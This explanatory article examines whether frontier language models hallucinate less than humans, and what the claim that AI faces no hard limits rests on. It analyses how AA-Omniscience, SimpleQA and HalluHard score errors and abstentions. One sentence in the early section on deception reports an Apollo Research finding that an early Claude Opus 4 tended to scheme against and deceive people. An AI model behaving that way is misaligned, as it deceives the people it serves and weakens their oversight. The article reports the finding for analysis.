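# Whether frontier AI models hallucinate less than humans, and what the claim of no hard limits on AI rests on

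## The claim and the terms it depends on

Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini use large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. These programs sometimes produce a false statement that reads just like a true one, such as a wrong date or a ruling that no court made. Researchers and journalists call this hallucination.

On 22 May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told reporters in San Francisco that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans do. He was answering a question from the technology site TechCrunch, whose report BusinessGhana reprinted. At the same briefing he said that there are no "hard blocks" on what AI can do. The two claims are easy to confuse, and both are hard to interpret without knowing how a model comes to say something false and what counts as a hallucination.

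### How a model comes to state something false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. For a long answer, this happens hundreds or thousands of times.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model learns grammar, style and a great many facts, since these help with prediction. At this point it can continue a text but is not much use for answering questions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on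 tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems, until it behaves like an assistant.

Suppose someone asks a language model for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century poet. The model gives high probability to a year beginning with 18, based on other texts about poets. If this poet's birth year appeared often in the training text, that year will probably get most of the weight. If it appeared once or never, the weight may be spread over dozens of years, and the model still picks one. A wrong answer has the same form as a correct one and sounds just as confident. Nobody intended a falsehood, and no step in the procedure checked the year against a record. Post-training can make "I don't know" a more likely continuation, and a search tool can add the right record to the text the model works from, but the basic procedure includes neither.

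Deception is a different subject from hallucination, because a model can give a wrong birth year without any tendency to deceive. Press coverage tends to put the two side by side. TechCrunch's article, for example, went on from hallucination to a finding by Apollo Research, a safety institute, that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed a strong tendency to scheme against people and deceive them.

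### What counts as a hallucination

Getting a poet's birth year wrong is an error about the world. A model can also misrepresent a source the user supplied, for example by summarizing a two-year contract as lasting three years. The summary is judged only against the document, so it can fail by adding a true detail that the document doesn't contain. A third kind of error is an invented reference, where a model cites a paper or case that does not exist, or attaches the wrong title and authors to one that does.

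A false reference embarrassed Anthropic the week before Amodei spoke. Fortune (2025) reported that Olivia Chen, a data scientist at the company, had filed an expert report in a copyright dispute with music publishers, and that one citation in it, produced by Claude, was wrong. Chen was accused of citing a made-up academic report. An associate at Anthropic's law firm took the blame for the error, which a manual check had missed, and called it an "honest citation mistake". TechCrunch reported that Claude had got names and titles wrong. Anyone comparing human and machine error rates would have to decide whether to count this error against Claude, which made it, or the person who failed to catch it.

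People, too, say false things in more than one way. Someone who calls a new neighbour Martin instead of Marvin has made a slip, and will usually accept the correction at once. Someone who answers "about 1850, I think" is guessing, and has told the listener so. A third way is to sincerely report a false memory. *Can't help hallucinating*, a newsletter post by wendywee, describes a friend who insisted that wendywee had told them about three brothers, when there are only two. This kind of error is probably the closest human counterpart to a model's hallucination, because it is specific, confident and honest.

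A hallucination usually means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. This definition includes both slips and confident inventions but excludes hedged guesses. A broader definition would count every false statement, and a narrower one might count only inventions. The choice can change whether models or humans are found to hallucinate less, because it determines how much ordinary human error counts.

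### What Amodei said, and what he may not have said

Amodei first said, "It really depends how you measure it". He then said he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", but added that they do so "in more surprising ways", conceding a difference in kind. Many retellings omit all of these qualifications.

Amodei's larger point was that hallucination is not a limitation on Anthropic's path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which TechCrunch defined as AI with human-level intelligence or better. He said people are always looking for hard blocks, and "They're nowhere to be seen." Later in the briefing, he said that television broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes all the time, and that an AI's mistakes therefore do not count against its intelligence. He acknowledged that the confidence with which models present falsehoods might be a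 problem.

TechCrunch found it hard to verify whether AI models hallucinate less than humans, mainly because most hallucination benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) compare models with one another, not with people. The trend among models was also unclear. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 hallucinated less than early systems, but the company's newer reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, hallucinated more than earlier reasoning models.

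A second version of the remark, if genuine, would better support the claim. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Amodei also made the claim at VivaTech 2025, a technology fair in Paris. He supposedly said that if hallucination means "confidently saying something that's wrong, humans do that a lot", and cited studies in which Claude models gave more accurate answers than human participants. The article also mentions internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on structured factual quizzes.

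Business Today's article is dated 26 May 2025, so Amodei cannot have spoken by then at VivaTech 2025, which opened in June. VivaTech (2025) had announced the fair for 11 to 14 June, with Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, among the speakers. Forrester's *What To Expect At Viva Technology 2025* (2025), a preview from the week before the fair, confirms the dates and also lists Krieger for Anthropic. The confusion may have arisen because VivaTech had scheduled Amodei to speak on 22 May 2024, exactly a year before the San Francisco briefing, but that is a guess.

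Business Today gives no title, author, sample size, question set or score for the studies, so they can't be identified. Amodei also said "I suspect" when he answered TechCrunch, which would have been odd if he had such results to hand. It is safest to treat the San Francisco remark as the claim, and to read it as an informed hunch.

Amodei does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn the comparison since. Anthropic gives its customers a warning consistent with his caveat about surprising errors. In consumer terms dated 8 October 2025, archived by the tracking site ConductAtlas, the company warns that answers may look accurate because they are detailed and still be materially wrong. Amodei seems, if anything, more convinced that AI faces no hard limits. In September 2026 he called the pace of progress a warning sign, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth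 of AI* (2026). In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argued for slowing down to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which would make little sense if he expected progress to stall.

### Hassabis and Huang

TechCrunch contrasted Amodei's claim with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that today's models have too many "holes". Hassabis was not answering Amodei, as he had made the remark two days earlier, on stage at Google's developer conference. In the exchange, printed in Kantrowitz (2025), *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, he was talking about inconsistency and hardly about hallucination. His examples were a school maths problem that a chatbot cannot solve and a basic game that it cannot play. He complained that any user can find an obvious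 flaw within minutes, whereas for AGI he would want a team of experts to need a couple of months.

He also defined AGI more demandingly than most, as a system that can do everything human brains have shown they can do, including the work of Einstein and Mozart. Even so, he put AGI five to ten years away and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. He expected researchers to fix the shortfall he described, so it was not a hard limit, meaning a barrier that no amount of computing power, data or engineering can remove. He and Amodei disagree less than TechCrunch's contrast suggests. He maintained his objection after OpenAI released GPT-5 later in 2025, telling an interviewer, "We are lacking consistency", according to Analytics India Magazine. In May 2026 he closed Google's conference with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity", which Semafor reports he chose deliberately.

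Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a much stronger claim than Amodei when he told the broadcaster CNBC that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* called this plainly untrue, but granted that he may have meant "much less" or "rarely enough not to notice". Huang had been more careful in November 2024. ITC.ua (2024) reported his account of how training and longer "thinking" improve a model's answers, and in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* he conceded that people still could not fully trust even the best answers. A single clear hallucination from a current model is enough to refute Huang's later claim, but not Amodei's, which only compares models with humans.

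### Two claims, and why they come apart

Amodei's remarks contain a comparative claim, that models hallucinate less than people, and a barrier claim, that hallucination does not block the way to AGI. He holds the barrier claim as one case of something more general. In remarks that Nukta reported, he said that "everything humans do is eventually going to be done by AI systems". ("Eventually" matters here, since a path without barriers can still be long.)

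His argument for the barrier claim does not depend on the comparative claim. He argues that broadcasters and politicians get things wrong without anyone concluding that they lack intelligence, so errors do not show a lack of intelligence in a machine either. This reasoning works as long as people err at all, even if models err twice as often. It leaves open whether the models' errors are of a kind that does more damage, and his caveat about surprising errors gives some reason to ask.

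Models could make fewer errors than people and still face a hard limit. Hassabis said in the same interview that errors in a model's picture of the world can compound over longer plans. In a made-up example, a job has 100 steps, errors occur independently at each step, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. A model that errs on 1% of steps and catches none of its errors will finish the job properly 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. A person who errs on 3% of steps but catches nine errors in ten has an effective error rate of 0.3%, and will finish properly about 74% of the time. The model errs a third as often as the person but succeeds half as often. If no engineering could make models catch their own errors, the comparative claim could be true even though the barrier claim was false.

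The comparative claim could also be false while the barrier claim stands. Models might err more than people today, but their error rate could keep falling, or search tools and checking software could catch the errors before they do harm. According to The Decoder, hallucinations are a by-product of the probability-based design of language models, and no patch will remove them. Even if that is right, some permanent error would not settle the matter, because the human error rate has never reached zero either.

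Part of the dispute is over what "AGI" means. TechCrunch read Amodei as willing to call a system AGI even if it still hallucinates, and noted that many people's definitions would exclude such a system. If the definition requires reliability, a system that hallucinates at a serious rate is not AGI. If it requires only human-level performance across most intellectual work, whether such a system qualifies depends on how much harm its errors do.

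### What a comparison has to fix

The most useful part of Amodei's answer is "It really depends how you measure it." The result depends partly on which people the models are compared with. Amodei's examples are broadcasters and politicians, who often speak live and on many subjects, and politicians sometimes have a motive to distort the truth. A reference librarian with an afternoon to research the answers would be harder for a model to match.

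The comparison also depends on which questions are asked. People mostly talk about things they know, but a general quiz also covers things they don't. Random adults asked about enzyme chemistry will do worse than any current model, which shows the breadth of the model's knowledge more than a human habit of making things up. Business Today confined the claim to "well-defined factual settings" and reported that models remain prone to error in open-ended ones. Whatever its source, that qualification is sensible, because a page of advice can contain many separate errors, unlike a quiz answer, which is either right or wrong.

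A fair comparison also gives models and people the same tools, because a closed-book test, which allows no documents or search, measures something different from a test with web access. Answers based on search still need checking. Anthropic tells users on its help pages to look at the web pages Claude cites, because the quality of an answer depends on its sources.

Finally, the comparison depends on whether wrong answers are divided by the number of questions asked or the number answered. If a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, while a person answers only 40, gets 15 wrong and declines the rest, then the person was wrong on 15% of the questions asked and the model on 30%. Of the questions each answered, the person was wrong on 37.5% and the model still on 30%. These results support Amodei's claim only if "I don't know" responses are left out of the count.

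## Tests of what models recall without sources

Calculating both error shares for a model requires a test that counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, does this for most frontier models. The test is closed-book, so it measures what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it can't. In its results, the same answers can put a model near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another, depending on the denominator.

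### How AA-Omniscience works

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose fields where people increasingly use language models and need exact facts, and avoided trivia.

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people only reviewed and validated them. The agent drew facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and turned them into questions with one short answer, usually a name, a date or a number. It then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on having seen a particular document. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the agent narrowed it to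 a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because that date is a fact about the documentation rather than Python.

The agent also filtered the questions for difficulty. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, so they tested each one on models from many of the leading developers and used the results to keep the set hard.

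Models then answer without documents, search or other tools. The prompt names the topic, asks for only the answer, and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Ordinary users rarely add that last instruction, so models may well abstain more on this test than in everyday use.

Another model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. At launch this was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human markers better than the three alternatives that Jackson and colleagues tried. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model can't be certain without a reference table counts as not attempted. So does a hedged guess. The marking instructions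 give the example of a reply stating that the model doesn't know who devised a thought experiment, then suggesting two names.

The marking is rough in places. Under the grading instructions, "1.5" is wrong if the correct answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, but 1.75 metres is an acceptable height for a man who is 1.73 metres tall. Some answers marked wrong are therefore near misses that few people would call hallucinations.

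### Three scores from the same answers

Jackson and colleagues compute three scores from the number of correct answers (c), partially correct answers (p), incorrect answers (i) and abstentions (a):

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model got right. The hallucination rate covers only the questions it did not get right, and is the share of those on which it stated something false instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. The rate is easily misread. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, explained it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, which is usually a much lower number. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash er smart* pointed out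 that this did not mean 91% of its answers were false.

The net score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one and an abstention counts as zero, so guessing raises the score on average only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. A model that refused every question would score 0, and only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested at launch scored higher.

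### How the denominator decides who wins

The November 2025 launch figures allow rough estimates of the other error shares, if partially correct answers are ignored. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right and failed on the other 61%. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed, or about 49% of all questions. It therefore answered about 88% of all questions, and about 56% of those answers were wrong.

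Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and had a net score of 4.8. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it was wrong on about 31% of all questions and in 46% of the answers it gave. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, got only 16% right but had a hallucination rate of 26%. It was wrong on about 22% of all questions and in 58% of its given answers. (The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The paper has 26%.)

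For comparison, a hypothetical person who knows a little about a few of the 42 topics gets 4 out of 100 questions right and 6 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 90.

| | Right | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of given answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
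| Invented person | 4% | 6% | 60% | 6% | −2 |

The person gets by far the smallest share of all questions wrong and also has the lowest hallucination rate. By those measures, Amodei's claim would be false for all three models. But 60% of the answers the person gives are wrong, a higher share than for any of the models, and by that measure his claim would be true.

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly matters more to an employer who will send the model every question and act on whatever it returns.

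The net score combines right and wrong answers in one number, so it depends on how heavily a wrong answer counts. With one point subtracted for each wrong answer, the invented person comes second in the table, ahead of GPT-5, which gets almost ten times as many answers right. Jackson and colleagues mention that a future version could subtract half a point instead. Claude 4.1 Opus would then score about 20, GPT-5 14 and Haiku 5, and the person would drop to last place with 1. Whether half a point is fairer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a wrong drug dosage can do far more harm than a wrong answer in a quiz.

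### Results since launch

Only Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 scored above zero at launch. Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead within days, with a net score of 13 and an accuracy of 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis (2025) put its hallucination rate at 88%, far above Claude 4.1 Opus's 48%. Yet its accuracy and net score imply that about 43% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 46% for Opus. Opus therefore gave slightly less reliable answers despite its lower hallucination rate, though it admitted ignorance far more often.

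OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an even clearer case. In April 2026 it had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 57%, and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 20, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions. GPT-5 had been wrong on 49%, so the newer model made about a quarter fewer errors. The share of given answers that were wrong also fell, from 56% to 39%. The hallucination rate, however, divides wrong answers by all questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. It rose from 81% to 86% (37/43) because the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly fell even faster than the number it got wrong.

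A low hallucination rate can also mislead. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It stores so little knowledge that it could only get this rate by declining to answer almost every question it didn't know, which is most of the test.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1. The table gives the leading model on each score at four dates.

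| Date | Version | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (launch) | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

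The figures in the last row come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and describe only the start of November. Artificial Analysis lists a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same time.

Carbon's result differs in kind from those of earlier leaders. Its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right) was 11%, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 54. Together these imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and a little under 5% wrong, with abstentions and partial answers making up the rest. About 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most accurate model on the test, got 68% right with a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions and 24% of those it answered. Carbon recalled less than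 Fable 5.1, or at least answered fewer questions, and made about a fifth as many errors.

Argon, another model in Google's Gemini 4 series, was even more cautious. Its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46 and its rate was 4%, so it got fewer than half the questions right.

Until September the leading models had improved mostly by recalling more facts. Carbon improved on them by declining to answer when it was likely to be wrong, and it still recalled more than any model did at launch. This fits an earlier finding by Jackson and colleagues that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. They concluded that reliability depends partly on a model's design or training, and that developers could improve it without simply building bigger models.

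Press reports have muddled these figures. On 7 November, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gave Carbon a rate of 4.2%, although Artificial Analysis had reported 11% six days earlier. Voss most likely confused Carbon with Argon, whose rate was 4%. Someone may instead have divided Carbon's wrong answers by the total number of questions, which gives a figure close to 4.2%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate because it had the highest net score, although Argon had a lower hallucination rate.

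### Why 4.8 and 54 are not on the same scale

The scores of 4.8 and 54 come from different versions of the test, which Artificial Analysis warns are not directly comparable, so the difference is not a measured gain of 49 points. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis removed questions that nearly all current models answer correctly, along with the 600 it had already published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected ones that were ambiguous or contained errors. A different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, now grades the answers.

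Most models score lower on version 1.1 because it leaves out the easy questions. That alone would make a comparison with launch scores understate the improvement. But Fable 5.1's net score rose slightly, from 43 to 46. Corrected questions or the new marker may have helped it.

Version 1 gives a better measure of the trend, since models answered the same 6,000 questions from November 2025 to September 2026. Over those ten months, the best net score rose from 4.8 to 44 and the best accuracy from 39% to 67%. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an update to several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported that more robust grading had raised scores slightly, but this could explain very little of the 39-point gain in net score.

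### SimpleQA, and two models with the same accuracy

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an older closed-book test from OpenAI. It has 4,326 short questions about dates, people, places and similar facts. People wrote the questions, unlike those in AA-Omniscience. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers agreed. To make the test hard, the writers were shown four answers to each question from OpenAI's models and had to write a different question if all four were acceptable.

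SimpleQA, like AA-Omniscience, marks each response as a correct answer, an incorrect answer or an abstention. Jackson and colleagues based AA-Omniscience's net score on the SimpleQA paper's proposal to penalize wrong answers. The paper did not specify how large the penalty should be.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses SimpleQA to compare two small reasoning models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, o4-mini would be ahead by two points, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

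The newer model does not seem to recall more facts than the older one. It declined about half the questions, and almost all of those were ones that o4-mini had answered wrongly or would probably have got wrong. For every 100 questions, it gave two fewer correct answers and 49 fewer false ones than o4-mini. TechCrunch had noted a rise in hallucination among OpenAI's reasoning models, but within months the company had one that guessed far less often. Developers still have a reason to prefer the model that guesses when leaderboards count only correct answers.

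Despite its caution, GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong in 26 of every 48 answers it gave, or 54%, compared with 76% for o4-mini. The drop in errors looks much larger when measured per question asked than per answer given.

### Hard questions and missing people

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both select questions partly because models fail them, which inflates the error rate. Their results therefore don't show that chatbots get ordinary questions wrong a quarter or half of the time.

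Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 everyday questions correctly and misses 500. A test designer then keeps only the questions that at least one of several models, including this one, got wrong. That leaves all 500 of this model's misses and, say, another 500 questions that only other models missed. The filtering alone raises the model's error rate from 5% on the full set to 50% on the resulting 1,000-question test.

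The same filter can distort comparisons between models. The test includes every question that the models used for filtering missed, so a new model with just as many gaps in its knowledge, but in different places, would score better. Some of the progress since launch could therefore come from the filter, though it is unlikely to account for a rise in accuracy from 39% to 67%. The questions may also favour OpenAI's models, since GPT-5 wrote them, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this risk. GPT-5's own net score of about −10 suggests that any advantage was small.

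These questions make a comparison with people unfair to both sides. They were selected because models get them wrong, with no similar selection against people, which puts the models at a disadvantage. But they are also meant to be so specialized that only an expert would know the answer, and no one is an expert in tax law, pharmacology and Python libraries at once, so a typical person would know very few of the answers.

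AA-Omniscience reports scores only for models, so it has no human baseline. SimpleQA includes a figure that resembles one, from a check of the questions' quality. OpenAI had a third person answer a sample of 1,000 questions, and these answers matched the agreed ones 94.4% of the time. But the people answering could look things up, so the figure shows that the answers can be found and doesn't measure how many questions a person could answer from memory.

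Both people and models have taken GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even with web access. These scores show that experts often fail on hard questions in their own subject, but they are a poor measure of hallucination. GPQA is a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on reasoning, and its scores don't distinguish a confident mistake from a guess by someone who would have preferred to leave the question blank.

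A direct test of Amodei's claim on recall would give people AA-Omniscience without their phones, with the same instruction to abstain when unsure. Gemini 4 Carbon would almost certainly get far more questions right than any one person. To match its error rate across all questions, a person would have to give fewer than five wrong answers per 100 questions, which is easy for someone willing to say "I don't know" more than 90 times. Matching its error rate on only the questions it answers would be harder, because no more than about one in 14 of the person's answers could be wrong. People would need to be good at telling what they know from what they only think they know.

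## Tests of long answers, summaries and answers with web search

With web search, models can answer most of the short questions that they can't answer correctly from memory. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% right when it can search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and notes that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are probably faulty, so there is hardly any room for improvement.

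People also ask chatbots for legal research, computer code and explanations of scientific work. The answers can run to dozens of sentences, most of them right and a few wrong, so the error rate depends on what the tester counts.

### Counting claims or counting answers

To mark a long answer, a tester splits it into separate claims, usually with the help of another language model, and then checks each claim against a source. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. Curie was born in 1867, so one of the three claims is wrong. If the tester had counted her birthplace and birth year as a single claim, one of two would be wrong.

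The tester can then report either the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 30 claims. If the errors are independent, an answer has no errors with probability 0.98^30, or about 55%, so about 45% of answers contain an error. A developer could therefore advertise a 2% error rate for the same answers that a critic could describe as wrong nearly half the time.

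Errors in real answers tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a question may get several things wrong at once. At a 2% error rate, a hundred answers of 30 claims each would contain 60 wrong claims. If each affected answer had six of them, only ten answers would contain any error. Converting between the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with an error therefore requires knowing how the errors are spread.

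Vague answers lower both rates. A model that writes "Curie was born in the nineteenth century" is less likely to be wrong than one that gives a year, but its answer is also less useful.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions are bar-exam problems, such as whether a witness may testify about what the defendant told him the night before the alleged crime. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

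After the model's first answer, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources within the answer. For legal questions, the model must cite the exact page.

An automated marker extracts the claims that come with a citation and checks five from each answer. It searches the web and downloads full texts, including PDFs, to check first that the cited source exists and matches the citation, and then that it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. The claim failed the second check because SimpleQA requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

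Code rarely comes with citations, so in programming the marker reads the whole answer and looks for software packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist. A single invented function is enough to fail the answer. HalluHard reports the share of answers that contain a hallucination in programming, and the share of claims that are hallucinated in the other three fields. The headline figure is the plain average of all four rates.

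To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations. This gave up to 1,500 claims per model in each field, plus 600 programming answers. The table shows the hallucination rates, in per cent, of the two models that did best with search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
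|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The Decoder reported that Opus 4.5 with search gives incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases. These cases are individual claims, though readers could easily mistake them for whole answers. If each legal claim has an independent 33% chance of failing, an answer with five claims will contain at least one failure about 86% of the time. The project's web page, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives a rate of about 30% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking with search, but the paper reports 38% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

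Both models date from late 2025, and their successors may well do better. Without search or extended reasoning, GPT-5 had an average rate of 71.8%, while GPT-5.2, released four months later, had one of 58.8%. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same developer. GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, had the worst average of any model, 85.1%.

### What search does and does not fix

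Search lowered the rate in six of the eight comparisons in the table. The drops were large in research and medicine, and search also halved GPT-5.2-thinking's failures in programming. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming, but these increases of two and three points could be chance. Search seems to help most when a model must cite particular documents, and less predictably elsewhere.

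Fan and colleagues report wrong references and unsupported content separately for the research questions. With web search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

These categories appear to overlap. The published marking instructions for law also count any claim with a bad reference as a content failure, because no verified source supports it, and the instructions for research are similar. The results are therefore more informative when limited to claims with a sound reference. Among those claims, the share that the source did not fully support fell from about 74% without search to about 24% with search for Opus 4.5, but only from 64% to 48% for GPT-5.2-thinking, even though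 GPT-5.2-thinking nearly always cited a real source when it used search.

One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links their searches returned. Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia articles are easier to open and state their facts plainly, which may explain some of Claude's advantage, though a scientist might still prefer the original paper.

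### Long conversations and obscure facts

In the three fields with citations, models made more errors in later turns. Their earlier answers stay in the text they work from, and in the research field between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. This is a small example of the compounding that Demis Hassabis described. In programming, models made fewer errors in later turns, probably because those conversations tend to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

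Extended reasoning helped some models. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at the highest setting, although the medium setting did worse than the low one. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more also write longer answers, with more claims and references to get wrong.

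Fan and colleagues also tried 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist, such as the height of Mount Everbriar, and some about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a little-known artwork. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented things and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that the training text contains a little about an obscure work, enough to make a guess worthwhile but not enough to make it reliable.

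### How strict the marking is

A HalluHard failure can be anything from an invented court case to a trivial slip. The marker rejected one reference because it gave an article's pages as 637–644 when the article ends on page 645. A claim also fails if its source supports only part of it, even if everything in the claim is true. For example, a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck supported a model's general point about learning through struggle, but the marker rejected the claim about the book because the model had added sample questions for physics students that the book does not contain.

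This definition is broader than the usual one, which counts only false statements as hallucinations. It suits legal and medical work, where a reader relies on the citation. But a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims are false.

Two postgraduates tested the marker by checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers, which took around ten hours. They agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases on whether the source supported the claim, and the marker's judgments matched theirs in 87.9%. Its judgments on whether the reference was correct matched theirs in 97.0% of cases. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the marker on 94% of references and 86% of content judgments.

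The marker was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, so its mistakes partly cancel out. Even if all the disagreements over content were false alarms, a rate of 30% would fall only to about 18%. Harsh marking therefore can't fully explain the result, though it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

### Summaries of a supplied text

Vectara, an AI company, runs a well-known leaderboard for a simpler task. It gives each model a set of unpublished articles to summarize. HHEM, a program trained to detect hallucinations, compares each summary with its article and scores the summary from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

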